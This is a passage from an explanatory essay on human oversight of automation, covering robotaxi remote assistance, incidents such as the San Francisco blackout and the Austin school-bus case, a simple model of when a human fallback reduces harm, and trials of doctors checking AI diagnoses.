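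Tesla's robotaxis come closest to a before-and-after test because the company removed monitors from a single service. Motorhead counted 19 crashes with a monitor in the car. The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* reports 2.5 million paid miles by July, about 2.1 million of them with a monitor. That gives at most nine crashes per million miles with a monitor, compared with 12 without one. Including unpaid miles and miles driven after July would lower the monitored rate further, so the figures are slight evidence for keeping the monitor. But the service also moved to new cities and added a new car during the same months, and a few more or fewer crashes would change this result.

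Removing the driver does not guarantee a good record either. Cruise, then part of General Motors, also ran driverless cars in San Francisco. In 2023 one of them dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and the company took its driverless fleet off the road that October. Cruise did not publish the mileage that the IIHS researchers needed, so nobody knows whether its record was typical of driverless cars or unusually bad. Waymo is the most successful example of the approach, so its record may not represent driverless cars in general.

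Supporters of full automation could reply that planning to remove the driver improves safety indirectly, because a company that can't count on a driver has to build a better machine. This may well be true of Waymo, but crash rates can't confirm it, because we can't compare Waymo with an otherwise identical company that planned to keep the driver.

Waymo also relied on human supervision. It refused to sell supervised automation to the public, but it used safety drivers while developing its cars, and still does. Its test drivers were paid, and the company could train them and set their hours, whereas Tesla's customers supervise the car during their own trips, such as the drive home from work. Waymo's record is therefore an argument against making passive monitoring a permanent part of the product, but not against using it temporarily to find out whether the machine is ready.

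## What do people still do for cars that have no driver?

Companies that run robotaxis employ people to respond to the cars' requests for help, talk to passengers and fetch cars that get stuck. The job closest to driving is remote assistance, in which a distant worker sends the car guidance but does not steer it. This worker is like the more experienced colleague whom the night operator at the chemical plant can phone.

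### How a car asks for help

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their driverless vehicles use remote workers. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, answered for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. Its assistants can advise a truck but cannot steer, brake or accelerate it. Waymo described much the same role in its own reply, where the process goes roughly like this:

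1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle in its lane.
2. It sends a question to a pool of agents, and software assigns the question to one who is certified for that kind of request.
3. The car stays in charge of the driving and keeps trying to settle the question itself.
4. The agent answers, usually within seconds, or suggests a path.
5. The car checks the advice against what its sensors now show, then follows it, delays it or rejects it. The agent returns to the pool.

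In one of Waymo's examples, the car held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to ride into it.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in the Philippines. A message between a car and a centre typically takes about 150 milliseconds one way if the centre is in America, and 250 if it is abroad.

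All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles get help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo said that competitors could learn from the figures, and that a raw count is not very informative because its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent answers.

Waymo's staffing limits how much help its cars can get. Seventy agents on duty around the clock supply about 700,000 minutes a week, and the cars drive about four million miles in that time, so agents can give at most one minute of help for every five or six miles. They presumably give much less, since they spend some of their time waiting. But 30 seconds of help every three miles would fit within that limit, so the small number of agents doesn't prove that the cars rarely need them.

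Markey's office also criticised the delays, which ranged from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and argued that every millisecond counts when a car in danger needs guidance. This is a weak objection to remote advice, because an agent takes seconds to read and answer a question, so another tenth of a second hardly matters. A car that needed advice to avoid a crash would also be unsafe even with no delay.

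Delay matters more at Tesla, which lets its staff drive a car remotely as a last resort. They can take control when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and drive it at up to 10 mph. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds, in which a car at 10 mph covers about 1.3 metres, can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla did not disclose its delays. Waymo has a more limited tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph. Nobody has used it outside training, so the first agent who needs it will, like the night operator, rely on a skill practised only in exercises.

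According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and is working on a bill to regulate it.

### A better job than watching

Remote agents don't have to watch for trouble, which is the worst part of the night operator's job. Waymo's agents do not monitor any car between requests, so they don't have to spot a rare signal. They answer questions throughout a shift, which keeps them in practice with the common kinds. The car is also supposed to stay safe if nobody answers. Interiano says Aurora requires this of its trucks, which would, for example, pull off the freeway if nobody answered.

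Other ironies remain. A remote agent has only seconds to understand a scene that a driver would have watched develop. Some of the operators Bainbridge described came in early to avoid this problem, but a remote agent starts every request out of the loop. Waymo measures its agents on handling time as well as correctness, which may discourage them from looking longer.

The questions may also get harder as the cars improve. Motional, another robotaxi developer, told Markey that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 were about getting around unusual stationary obstacles. The cars now handle more of these themselves, and the share has fallen to about 6%. Motional did not give the totals, but its agents, like Bainbridge's operators, are now left mostly with other problems that the designers have not yet automated.

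The third difficulty is that many cars can need help at once. An agent can serve dozens of cars only because they usually need help at different times.

### An invented queue

Suppose each of Waymo's 70 agents takes 30 seconds to answer a request, and each of its 3,000 cars sends one request an hour. Both of these rates are invented. Together the agents could answer 140 requests a minute but would receive only 50, so they would be idle almost two-thirds of the time.

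Then 1,000 of the cars encounter a situation their software can't resolve, and each sends a request every five minutes. Together they send 200 requests a minute, and the other 2,000 cars send about 33. The agents can answer only about 140 of these 233 requests a minute, so the backlog grows by about 93 a minute.

The backlog would not grow at that rate for long, because a car waiting for an answer sends no new requests. If each affected car drives for five minutes after an answer before needing help again, the backlog levels off at a little under 600 cars, each waiting about four minutes per request. That is a long time to be stopped at a junction, and the calculation leaves out the cars stuck behind them, some of which may also need help.

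The company could avoid the backlog by having 117 agents on duty, though most would have little to do on an ordinary day, or by having the confused cars send half as many requests. The second remedy is cheaper, but the cars would have to make more decisions alone in the conditions that confuse them.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent an agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go. In a filing to California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) said that a car in this position waits until an agent handles its request. In its letter to Markey less than three weeks later, the company did not mention this and stressed that cars keep making their own decisions while a request is open. At some dark signals, then, the agent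 was what Baum and Laux call a gate, a person the process needs in order to continue.

The arrangement worked for several hours. Signals began to fail around noon, and 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area before 11 pm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above the usual number. Answers slowed, and cars waited at junctions on streets that were already jammed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

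The company counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some caused by ordinary traffic. In over 96% of them, the car eventually drove on, and people had to retrieve the rest. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars.

Even so, SFCTA reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times to get cars moved, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

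Philip Koopman, a safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. That management failure began before the blackout. The requests for human confirmation contributed to cars blocking the road. Waymo says it introduced them as a precaution during its early deployment, and was revising them to suit a larger fleet only after the blackout.

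Waymo has mainly responded by making its cars less dependent on people. It can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context so that they send fewer requests for help. Staff also receive an alert when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it can reduce the number of cars in service when its remote workers are overloaded. Doing so at five o'clock would have helped Waymo in San Francisco.

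An earthquake could be worse than the blackout, because it might cut off communications as well as power. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, notes that cars with no wireless connection could get no advice. He adds that robotaxis were blocking one another during the blackout, so agents may need to free particular cars first. Treating each request separately could make the delays compound.

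### Austin, 12 January 2026

Just before 8 am, a school bus stopped on a five-lane street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, so other drivers had to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

A driverless Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed, but there was no crash. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the incident. It is a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents.

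The companies had all assured Markey that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. That safeguard works only when the car can check the advice, so a wrong answer about a fact the car cannot check is more dangerous than a bad route. The car can reject a suggested path if it detects a cyclist about to enter it. But the Austin car requested help with the bus because it was uncertain, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

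A better rule would have kept the car stopped unless it had strong evidence that the bus was not loading, since waiting for a school bus to leave takes only a minute or two. Bainbridge's advice to let the machine stop automatically where stopping is simple and does little harm fits this case well, because the car had stopped correctly and the human check caused it to drive on.

Markey's office asked whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff doesn't explain the mistake. The NTSB has not said what the agent could see. The case also doesn't show that a driver would have done better, since five human drivers passed the same bus.

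The NTSB has since added an incident from 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. The agency has not yet determined a probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear until 2027 or early 2028.

Remote agents may have played no part in many of the other incidents. Austin's school district recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo updated its software to correct a defect that could make a car pass a school bus after slowing or stopping. NHTSA says most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the update. In November 2026, the regulator began examining whether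 the fix was adequate. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), Waymo says it has had no school-bus ticket since March.

Talk1370 reports that the Austin school district had asked Waymo to suspend its service during school pickup and drop-off, and that the company refused. The strongest argument for full automation depends on this kind of restriction.

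### When pulling over does the harm

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The robotaxi then tried to pull over out of traffic and dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

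California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and said the company had at first withheld footage of the dragging. Cruise disputed that claim. It recalled 950 cars to update their software so that a car would stay still after a collision like this one.

The car's automated safe stop caused the dragging, not a remote worker. The stop was based on the assumption that the side of the road was safer than the traffic lane. A driver would have known that a person had been hit and would probably have got out to look.

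By contrast, the NTSB reports that a Waymo car that struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026 stopped in its lane almost immediately, and that the child walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road. The agent had time to find out what had happened before the car needed to move. But Waymo told Markey that its cars are designed to pull over after a collision with or without confirmation from staff, which is safe only if the car can tell when somebody may be underneath it.

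Designers therefore cannot assume that either stopping or pulling over is always safe. The Cruise car should have stayed where it was, while the cars at San Francisco's dark junctions needed to get out of the way. Waymo still has trouble keeping its cars stopped when they should be. In late November 2026 it recalled all 4,488 of them for two faults, one of which was that they did not stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

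### Do these cars have "no human fallback"?

The companies argue that nobody has to act in time to prevent a crash. Interiano says Aurora's trucks operate safely without their assistants, and Waymo says its remote assistance isn't designed for avoiding collisions. The blackout is consistent with this, since the cars stood still when answers came late, whereas a Level 2 car may hit something if its driver responds late.

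Smith questions whether standing still is enough for a car to count as Level 4. He considers a car Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stop while it waits for advice, but arguably Level 3 if it pauses in a live lane in a way a human driver would not. The SAE standard sets no minimum for what counts as a safe stop, and he has spent four years pressing for one.

Over 96% of Waymo's long stops during the blackout ended with the car driving on, but that figure includes cars that drove on after an agent answered. The state's definition covers only stops in which a car "cannot proceed" without outside help, although Waymo says nobody can be certain that every car needed the help.

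Level 3 is still a misleading label for these cars, because a Level 3 driver may have only seconds to prevent a crash. San Francisco's agents had more time, and they had to prevent an obstruction rather than a crash. But the delay affected people outside the car, including whoever was waiting for the ambulance.

The cars therefore have "no human fallback" for avoiding collisions, but the service still needs people who can help within minutes, and enough of them for the worst day of the year. Waymo's cars achieved their low crash rates with such people on call, and those rates don't include incidents such as blocking a fire engine.

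Some of the people who help these cars don't work for Waymo. During the blackout, first responders moved at least two of the cars. City officials said at the hearing that this was not the responders' job, and Waymo's representatives acknowledged the point.

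## How can one calculate whether a human fallback reduces harm?

Waymo's crash records can't show whether a person in the seat would have made its cars safer, but a small model can show what the answer depends on. The model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. It has four quantities:

- *f* is the number of failures per million miles that would cause harm if nothing intervened.
- *r* is the share of those failures that a person catches in time.
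- *s* is the share that the machine makes safe by itself, for example by stopping.
- *h* is the number of harms per million miles that the person causes by intervening mistakenly.

The harm per million miles then depends on who deals with the failures:

- Person only: *f*(1 − *r*) + *h*
- Machine only: *f*(1 − *s*)
- Both: *f*(1 − *s*)(1 − *r*) + *h*

### How a better machine can make the pair worse

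Leaving *h* aside for now, suppose a car fails 20 times per million miles and its driver catches 95% of the failures, so one causes harm. Engineers then halve the failures to 10, but the driver now has less to do and catches only 60% of them, so four cause harm. The car fails half as often, but the car and driver together cause four times as much harm.

A fairly small decline in the driver's performance can cancel the improvement. If *r* falls from 0.95 to 0.90, the driver misses 10% of failures instead of 5%, and the pair is back to one harm per million miles. A car that fails less than once per million miles does better than the original pair even if its driver catches nothing. The danger is greatest in between, when failures are too rare to keep the driver alert but still common enough to matter. *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and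 Osyk, 2019) warns companies that supervising a test car gets harder as the car matures.

A sensible person would also check a better machine less, so some fall in *r* is reasonable. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates how far it should fall for someone who checks AI-written drafts and weighs the time spent looking for an error against the harm of missing it. If this person knows how often the AI is wrong, the number of errors that get through stays constant as the AI improves, because the reduced checking exactly offsets the improvement. The number starts to fall only when the AI is so good that checking is no longer worth the time. In the car example, the car and driver together would stay at one harm. To reach four, the driver would have to believe the car fails a quarter as often as it does.

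Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a similar conclusion from a different model, in which workers divide limited effort among projects. A better AI can reduce the workers' total output if they overrate it, but not if they judge it correctly. Both models assume that people choose how much effort to put in. That may describe an office worker skimming a draft, but not a driver fighting sleep. Telling that driver the true failure rate would not help much.

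An employer could pay people to stay alert. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder*, researchers Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that the pay needed rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. An organisation might then rationally prefer a less reliable AI, or no human check.

### Do people miss more failures when failures are rare?

The best-known experiment on this, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), is only partly about rarity. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions and missed some. For some participants the routine was equally reliable throughout, and for others it alternated between high and low reliability every ten minutes. After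 about 20 minutes, people with the steady routine were substantially worse at catching what it missed than those with the alternating one. When watching for malfunctions was their only task, people caught them very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), an earlier report from the same laboratory by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, describes a version of the experiment with 24 people. The automated routine caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute block at its most reliable, and 9 at its least reliable. People whose routine changed in reliability soon caught more than 80% of what it missed. Among people whose routine stayed constant, those with the more reliable version did no worse at detecting malfunctions than those with the less reliable one, which surprised the researchers. The experiments therefore show that steady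 automation lowers *r*, but not that rarer failures do. Even the more reliable routine missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, far more than any car on sale would.

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching images for a target, such as a knife in an X-ray of a bag, are more likely to miss it when targets seldom appear. This is called the low-prevalence effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when a tenth of the images or fewer contain one. The effect can be much larger for very rare targets. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looking for illegal items spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.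 Players may have missed the rarest items partly because they were less familiar with how those items looked.

A test with professionals avoided that problem by using the same images twice. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that researchers slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. In the clinic, where cancer is rare, the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Wolfe, one of the researchers, suggests in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that rarity may explain about half of the cancers that screening misses.

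*Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* found that people miss the rarer of two targets more often than the more common one even when the display keeps changing, as a driver's view does. Rarity therefore seems to lower *r*, but we can't tell from these experiments what *r* would be for a car that fails ten times in a million miles.

Rarity may also lower *h*. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that people looking for rare targets usually find fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms. But of the seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, only mixing in bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done improved detection, and this also increased false alarms.

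### When the machine does better alone

Suppose *f* = 10, *r* = 0.6 and *h* = 0.5. With a person as the only fallback, there are 4.5 harms per million miles, with four from failures the person misses and 0.5 from mistaken interventions. With the machine as the only fallback, there are fewer harms if *s* exceeds 0.55. The machine can therefore reduce harm more than the person even if it handles a slightly smaller share of failures, because in this model it makes no mistaken interventions.

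A developer that can build a safe stop may also keep the person, so the machine alone also has to do better than the machine and the person together. The table keeps *r* at 0.6 and *h* at 0.5.

| Failures (*f*) | Share the machine makes safe (*s*) | Harm, person only | Harm, machine only | Harm, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

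At the break-even point in the first row, using both the person and the machine is much better than using either alone. With *s* = 0.9, the person still helps a little. But if failures halve to five per million miles, the machine leaves only 0.5 unhandled. The person then prevents 0.3 failures and causes 0.5 harms by mistake, doing more harm than good despite being as skilled as before. In general, adding a person to the machine reduces harm only if *f*(1 − *s*)*r* is greater than *h*.

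The small benefit in the second row is also uncertain. The person now faces one failure per million miles instead of ten, so *r* would probably fall, and if it fell below 0.5, the person would increase harm. If *h* fell too, the person might still reduce harm. With *r* = 0.3 and *h* = 0.25, for example, there would be 0.95 harms with the person and 1.0 with the machine alone. A difference that small could easily be within measurement error.

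### What the model leaves out

The formula for having both assumes that the person is as good at catching the failures the machine can't handle as at catching any others, which is often too optimistic. Low sun can blind a camera and a driver at the same moment, and if the two always missed the same failures, the person would add only *h*. Even two looks by the same kind of observer are not independent. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports that, in one set of displays that people searched twice, they missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, against 6.8% expected by chance. But the person can also be better at catching the failures the machine can't handle, since a driver may easily recognise something that the software fails to recognise.

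The model counts a scraped bumper and a death as one harm each. A person whose mistakes mostly cause scrapes, but who catches failures that would have killed someone, is worth keeping even in the last row of the table. Car engineers already consider a malfunction's severity, along with how often people are exposed to it and whether the driver could control it, according to the University of York's *Controllability in a highly automated driving context* (2020). Some harm also occurs outside the car. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles*, found that drivers who take over voluntarily can disturb the traffic behind them, and that the disturbance grows as it spreads backwards.

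The machine can also intervene mistakenly, as when Cruise's robotaxi pulled over with a woman trapped underneath, so a full model would include a separate *h* for the machine.

A developer also has to decide before it knows *f*. RAND, a US research institute, put the human rate at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By a standard statistical rule, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles in total without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. Waymo's cars had covered roughly that distance by June 2026, and engineers keep changing the software along the way. Methods such as the one in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) by Zhao, Salako and colleagues combine road tests with earlier evidence, which may reduce the distance needed but makes the result depend on how good that evidence is.

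Finally, a person who reports faults can lower *f* in later versions. That makes safety drivers useful even when they prevent few crashes, though a car can also record its own near misses.

### What a developer would have to measure

Waymo has published an example of how to estimate some of these quantities. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven near Phoenix, nearly all with a trained operator behind the wheel. Whenever an operator took over, the company simulated what the car would have done otherwise and how other road users might have reacted. It then added the event to a library for testing later software.

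With operators on board, the cars had 19 actual contacts with other road users or objects, and the simulations found 27 more that the operators had prevented. This implies that the cars would have had about 7.5 contacts per million miles without operators, and that the operators prevented 59% of them. But in 13 of the 19 actual contacts, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, which an operator could seldom have prevented. Excluding those 13 raises the share prevented to 82%. The estimate of *r* depends heavily on which contacts count as failures a person could have caught. It also comes from trained operators and mostly minor contacts, so it does not measure how well car owners would prevent serious crashes.

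The same data show why *h* matters. More than 99.9% of takeovers prevented no contact, which implies at least 29,000 takeovers. Most were unrelated to safety. But if one in 10,000 had caused a harm, *h* would have been about 0.5 per million miles, as in the invented example.

One can measure *h* by running the simulation on crashes that follow a takeover. In 2018 a Waymo test driver took control when a car to the left moved abruptly towards the Waymo vehicle, and the resulting collision injured a motorcyclist, according to Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018). Digital Trends quoted Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, as saying that the company's simulation showed the Waymo vehicle would have slowed, moved over slightly within its lane and avoided the collision. If so, this crash counts towards *h*. Waymo had an interest in the result of its own simulation, so an outside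 body should be able to repeat such tests.

To estimate *s*, the developer has to make parts of the system fail on a test track and in simulation, then count how often the car reaches a state that is safe for everyone around it. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes comparing estimated collision rates with human benchmarks before removing the driver, and says that neither simulation nor real driving is enough on its own.

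Measuring *r* from real failures would take too long in a mature system. At one failure per million miles, a developer would need 100 million supervised miles to see 100 failures. The developer can plant failures instead, as *EduPanel* (2026) did with an AI that rates videos of teaching. Experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. If only 1% of the AI's ratings were wrong, experts who objected at those rates would catch about four of the ten errors in every thousand ratings and object to 99 correct ratings.

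But the experts seldom acted on their objections. They revised their own ratings in 21% of the cases with a planted error and in 17% of those without. A developer that counted objections would get a much higher *r* than one that counted corrections, and in a car only the correction prevents a crash. The developer can't rely on how confident people feel, either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

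Planting failures also makes them more common, which keeps people alert and inflates *r*. The radiology researchers limited this problem by spreading their 50 cancers over nine months of ordinary work. A carmaker would have to plant failures just as rarely, on public roads, and have a second safeguard ready whenever the driver misses one.

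## Should a professional check an AI's judgement, or should the AI decide alone?

A doctor who checks an AI's diagnosis usually has minutes rather than seconds, and taking that time doesn't cause an accident. But the irony Bainbridge considered most serious still applies. If a hospital buys an AI because it diagnoses better than the hospital's doctors, those doctors may not be able to tell when it is wrong.

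*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from medicine and other fields that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pairs did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. Many people had expected the pairs to do better than either.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had fifty physicians work through difficult written cases and gave some of the physicians access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't test why the doctors gained so little. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, the researchers suggested that the doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct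 suggestions that contradicted them.

Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026) that doctors should leave the cognitive parts of medicine to AI. Where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, they argue, having people correct its errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance" (quoted in Medical Economics). The American Medical Association insists that doctors must remain central to care, according to Owens in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). Both sides have an interest in the answer, since Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist who backs AI companies and the association represents doctors.

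### Trials with newer systems

AI now helps doctors more than it did in Goh's first trial. Even a second trial with GPT-4 found a benefit. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes this trial, in which 92 physicians decided how to manage five written cases. Those with the model scored 6.5 percentage points higher but took about two minutes longer per case.

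*From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and a customised GPT system each assessed a case independently, and the system then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% using ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either AI-assisted score.

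In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After answering alone, each physician saw the AI's answer with the sources it cited, and could then change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The table sets these results beside Goh's first trial. The tests differ, so only comparisons within a row mean much.

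| Trial | Model | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | Custom GPT | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Llama-4 Scout with a search system | 70.8% | 82.6% | about 87.5% (calculated from the published counts) |

In *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (2026), 81 orthopaedic physicians assessed 307 patients' cases. The AI alone scored 80.0%, compared with 65.4% for the most experienced physicians working unaided. Physicians at every level of experience did better when they saw the AI's output.

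*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used questions that family doctors and other generalists had sent to specialists. The 101 physicians in the trial wrote better plans with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but still scored below many AI systems working alone. The physicians often left out good recommendations the model had given them. Those who used it exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it per case on average.

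None of these trials found doctors with AI clearly ahead of AI alone. But a high average score doesn't make an AI safe. Wu and colleagues judged that following a system's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, mostly because the advice left out something important. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

The tests also favour the AI. In most of them, the doctor and the AI read the same written case, prepared after somebody has already examined the patient and decided what to record. A doctor in a clinic can notice that a patient is short of breath, but an AI reading the notes can't unless someone has written it down. Wu and colleagues' scoring was strict about omissions, so a doctor who wrote a short plan could lose marks for leaving out advice they would have given a real patient.

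There is much less evidence about what happens to patients. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, uses a system that reads a clinician's notes and shows a green, yellow or red light. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) covered 39,849 visits and found fewer errors with the system. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 103 clinicians, using GPT-4o, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Reviewers rated diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the system, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had it and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the AI but was still compatible with no effect.

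The trial had too few failures to detect a small benefit. It also had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show whether patients would have done better without the clinician's judgement.

### Accepting bad advice and overruling good advice

A person who makes the final decision can get it wrong by accepting wrong advice or by rejecting correct advice. The skin-disease study counted both errors. The relevant decisions are those in which only the physician or only the AI was right at first.

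| Did the physician think a cited source supported the AI's answer? | AI right, physician wrong | Physician switched to the AI's answer | Physician right, AI wrong | Physician kept own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 121 | 93 (77%) | 23 | 8 (35%) |
| No | 50 | 17 (34%) | 25 | 23 (92%) |

The physicians rejected 61 correct answers from the AI and kept 31 correct answers of their own. They would have scored higher if they had copied the AI every time.

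The same comparison works for any pair. Suppose the machine is right in *M* of these disagreements and the person in *P*. The person accepts a share *a* of the right advice and keeps a share *k* of their own right answers. Checking then beats copying the machine only if

*kP* > (1 − *a*)*M*.

Here *P* was 48 and *M* was 171. With *k* at about 65%, the physicians would have needed to accept at least 82% of the correct advice to do as well as the AI alone, but they accepted 64%. Matching the AI gets harder as it improves. If the AI is right in 95 of every 100 disagreements, a doctor who catches all five of its mistakes still does worse than the AI alone if they also overrule it in more than five of the other 95.

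The physicians sensibly used the citations as a guide. The AI was right 93% of the time when at least one source supported its answer, as judged by a majority of the physicians who rated it. But when the AI was wrong and a physician thought a source supported its answer, the physician usually gave up a correct answer. Chanda and colleagues warn that a source can discuss the right disease and drug without establishing the answer.

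The paper emphasises this danger, but the physicians' doubts also made them miss correct answers. Even when a physician found no supporting source, the AI was right in two-thirds of the disagreements. The physicians' scepticism in those cases saved 23 correct answers and lost 33.

These figures come from 46 physicians, and the crucial 35% is based on only 23 decisions. The questions also came from existing exam collections, which the model may have seen in training. On case reports published after its training, the same model with the same kind of search system named the right diagnosis only 62% of the time. Those questions were open-ended, so they were harder to get right by chance, but the result suggests that copying the AI would work less well on unfamiliar cases.

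Other studies show each error separately. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Lahore in which 44 physicians could consult GPT-4o on six written cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of its suggestions. Those physicians averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, although all 44 had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers.

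Bihorac also describes a 2023 study of 457 American clinicians. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI, and showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the AI had used did little to help.

Clinicians also ignore good advice. In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the system had shown a red light, and judged 92% of its advice to be safe and appropriate or mostly so. Clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of the cases, and the experts thought 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Yet *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an earlier review of records from the same clinics, 67 of the system's 115 harmful recommendations ended up in the final notes. Telling clinicians simply to trust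 the AI more, or less, would therefore reduce one of these errors and increase the other.

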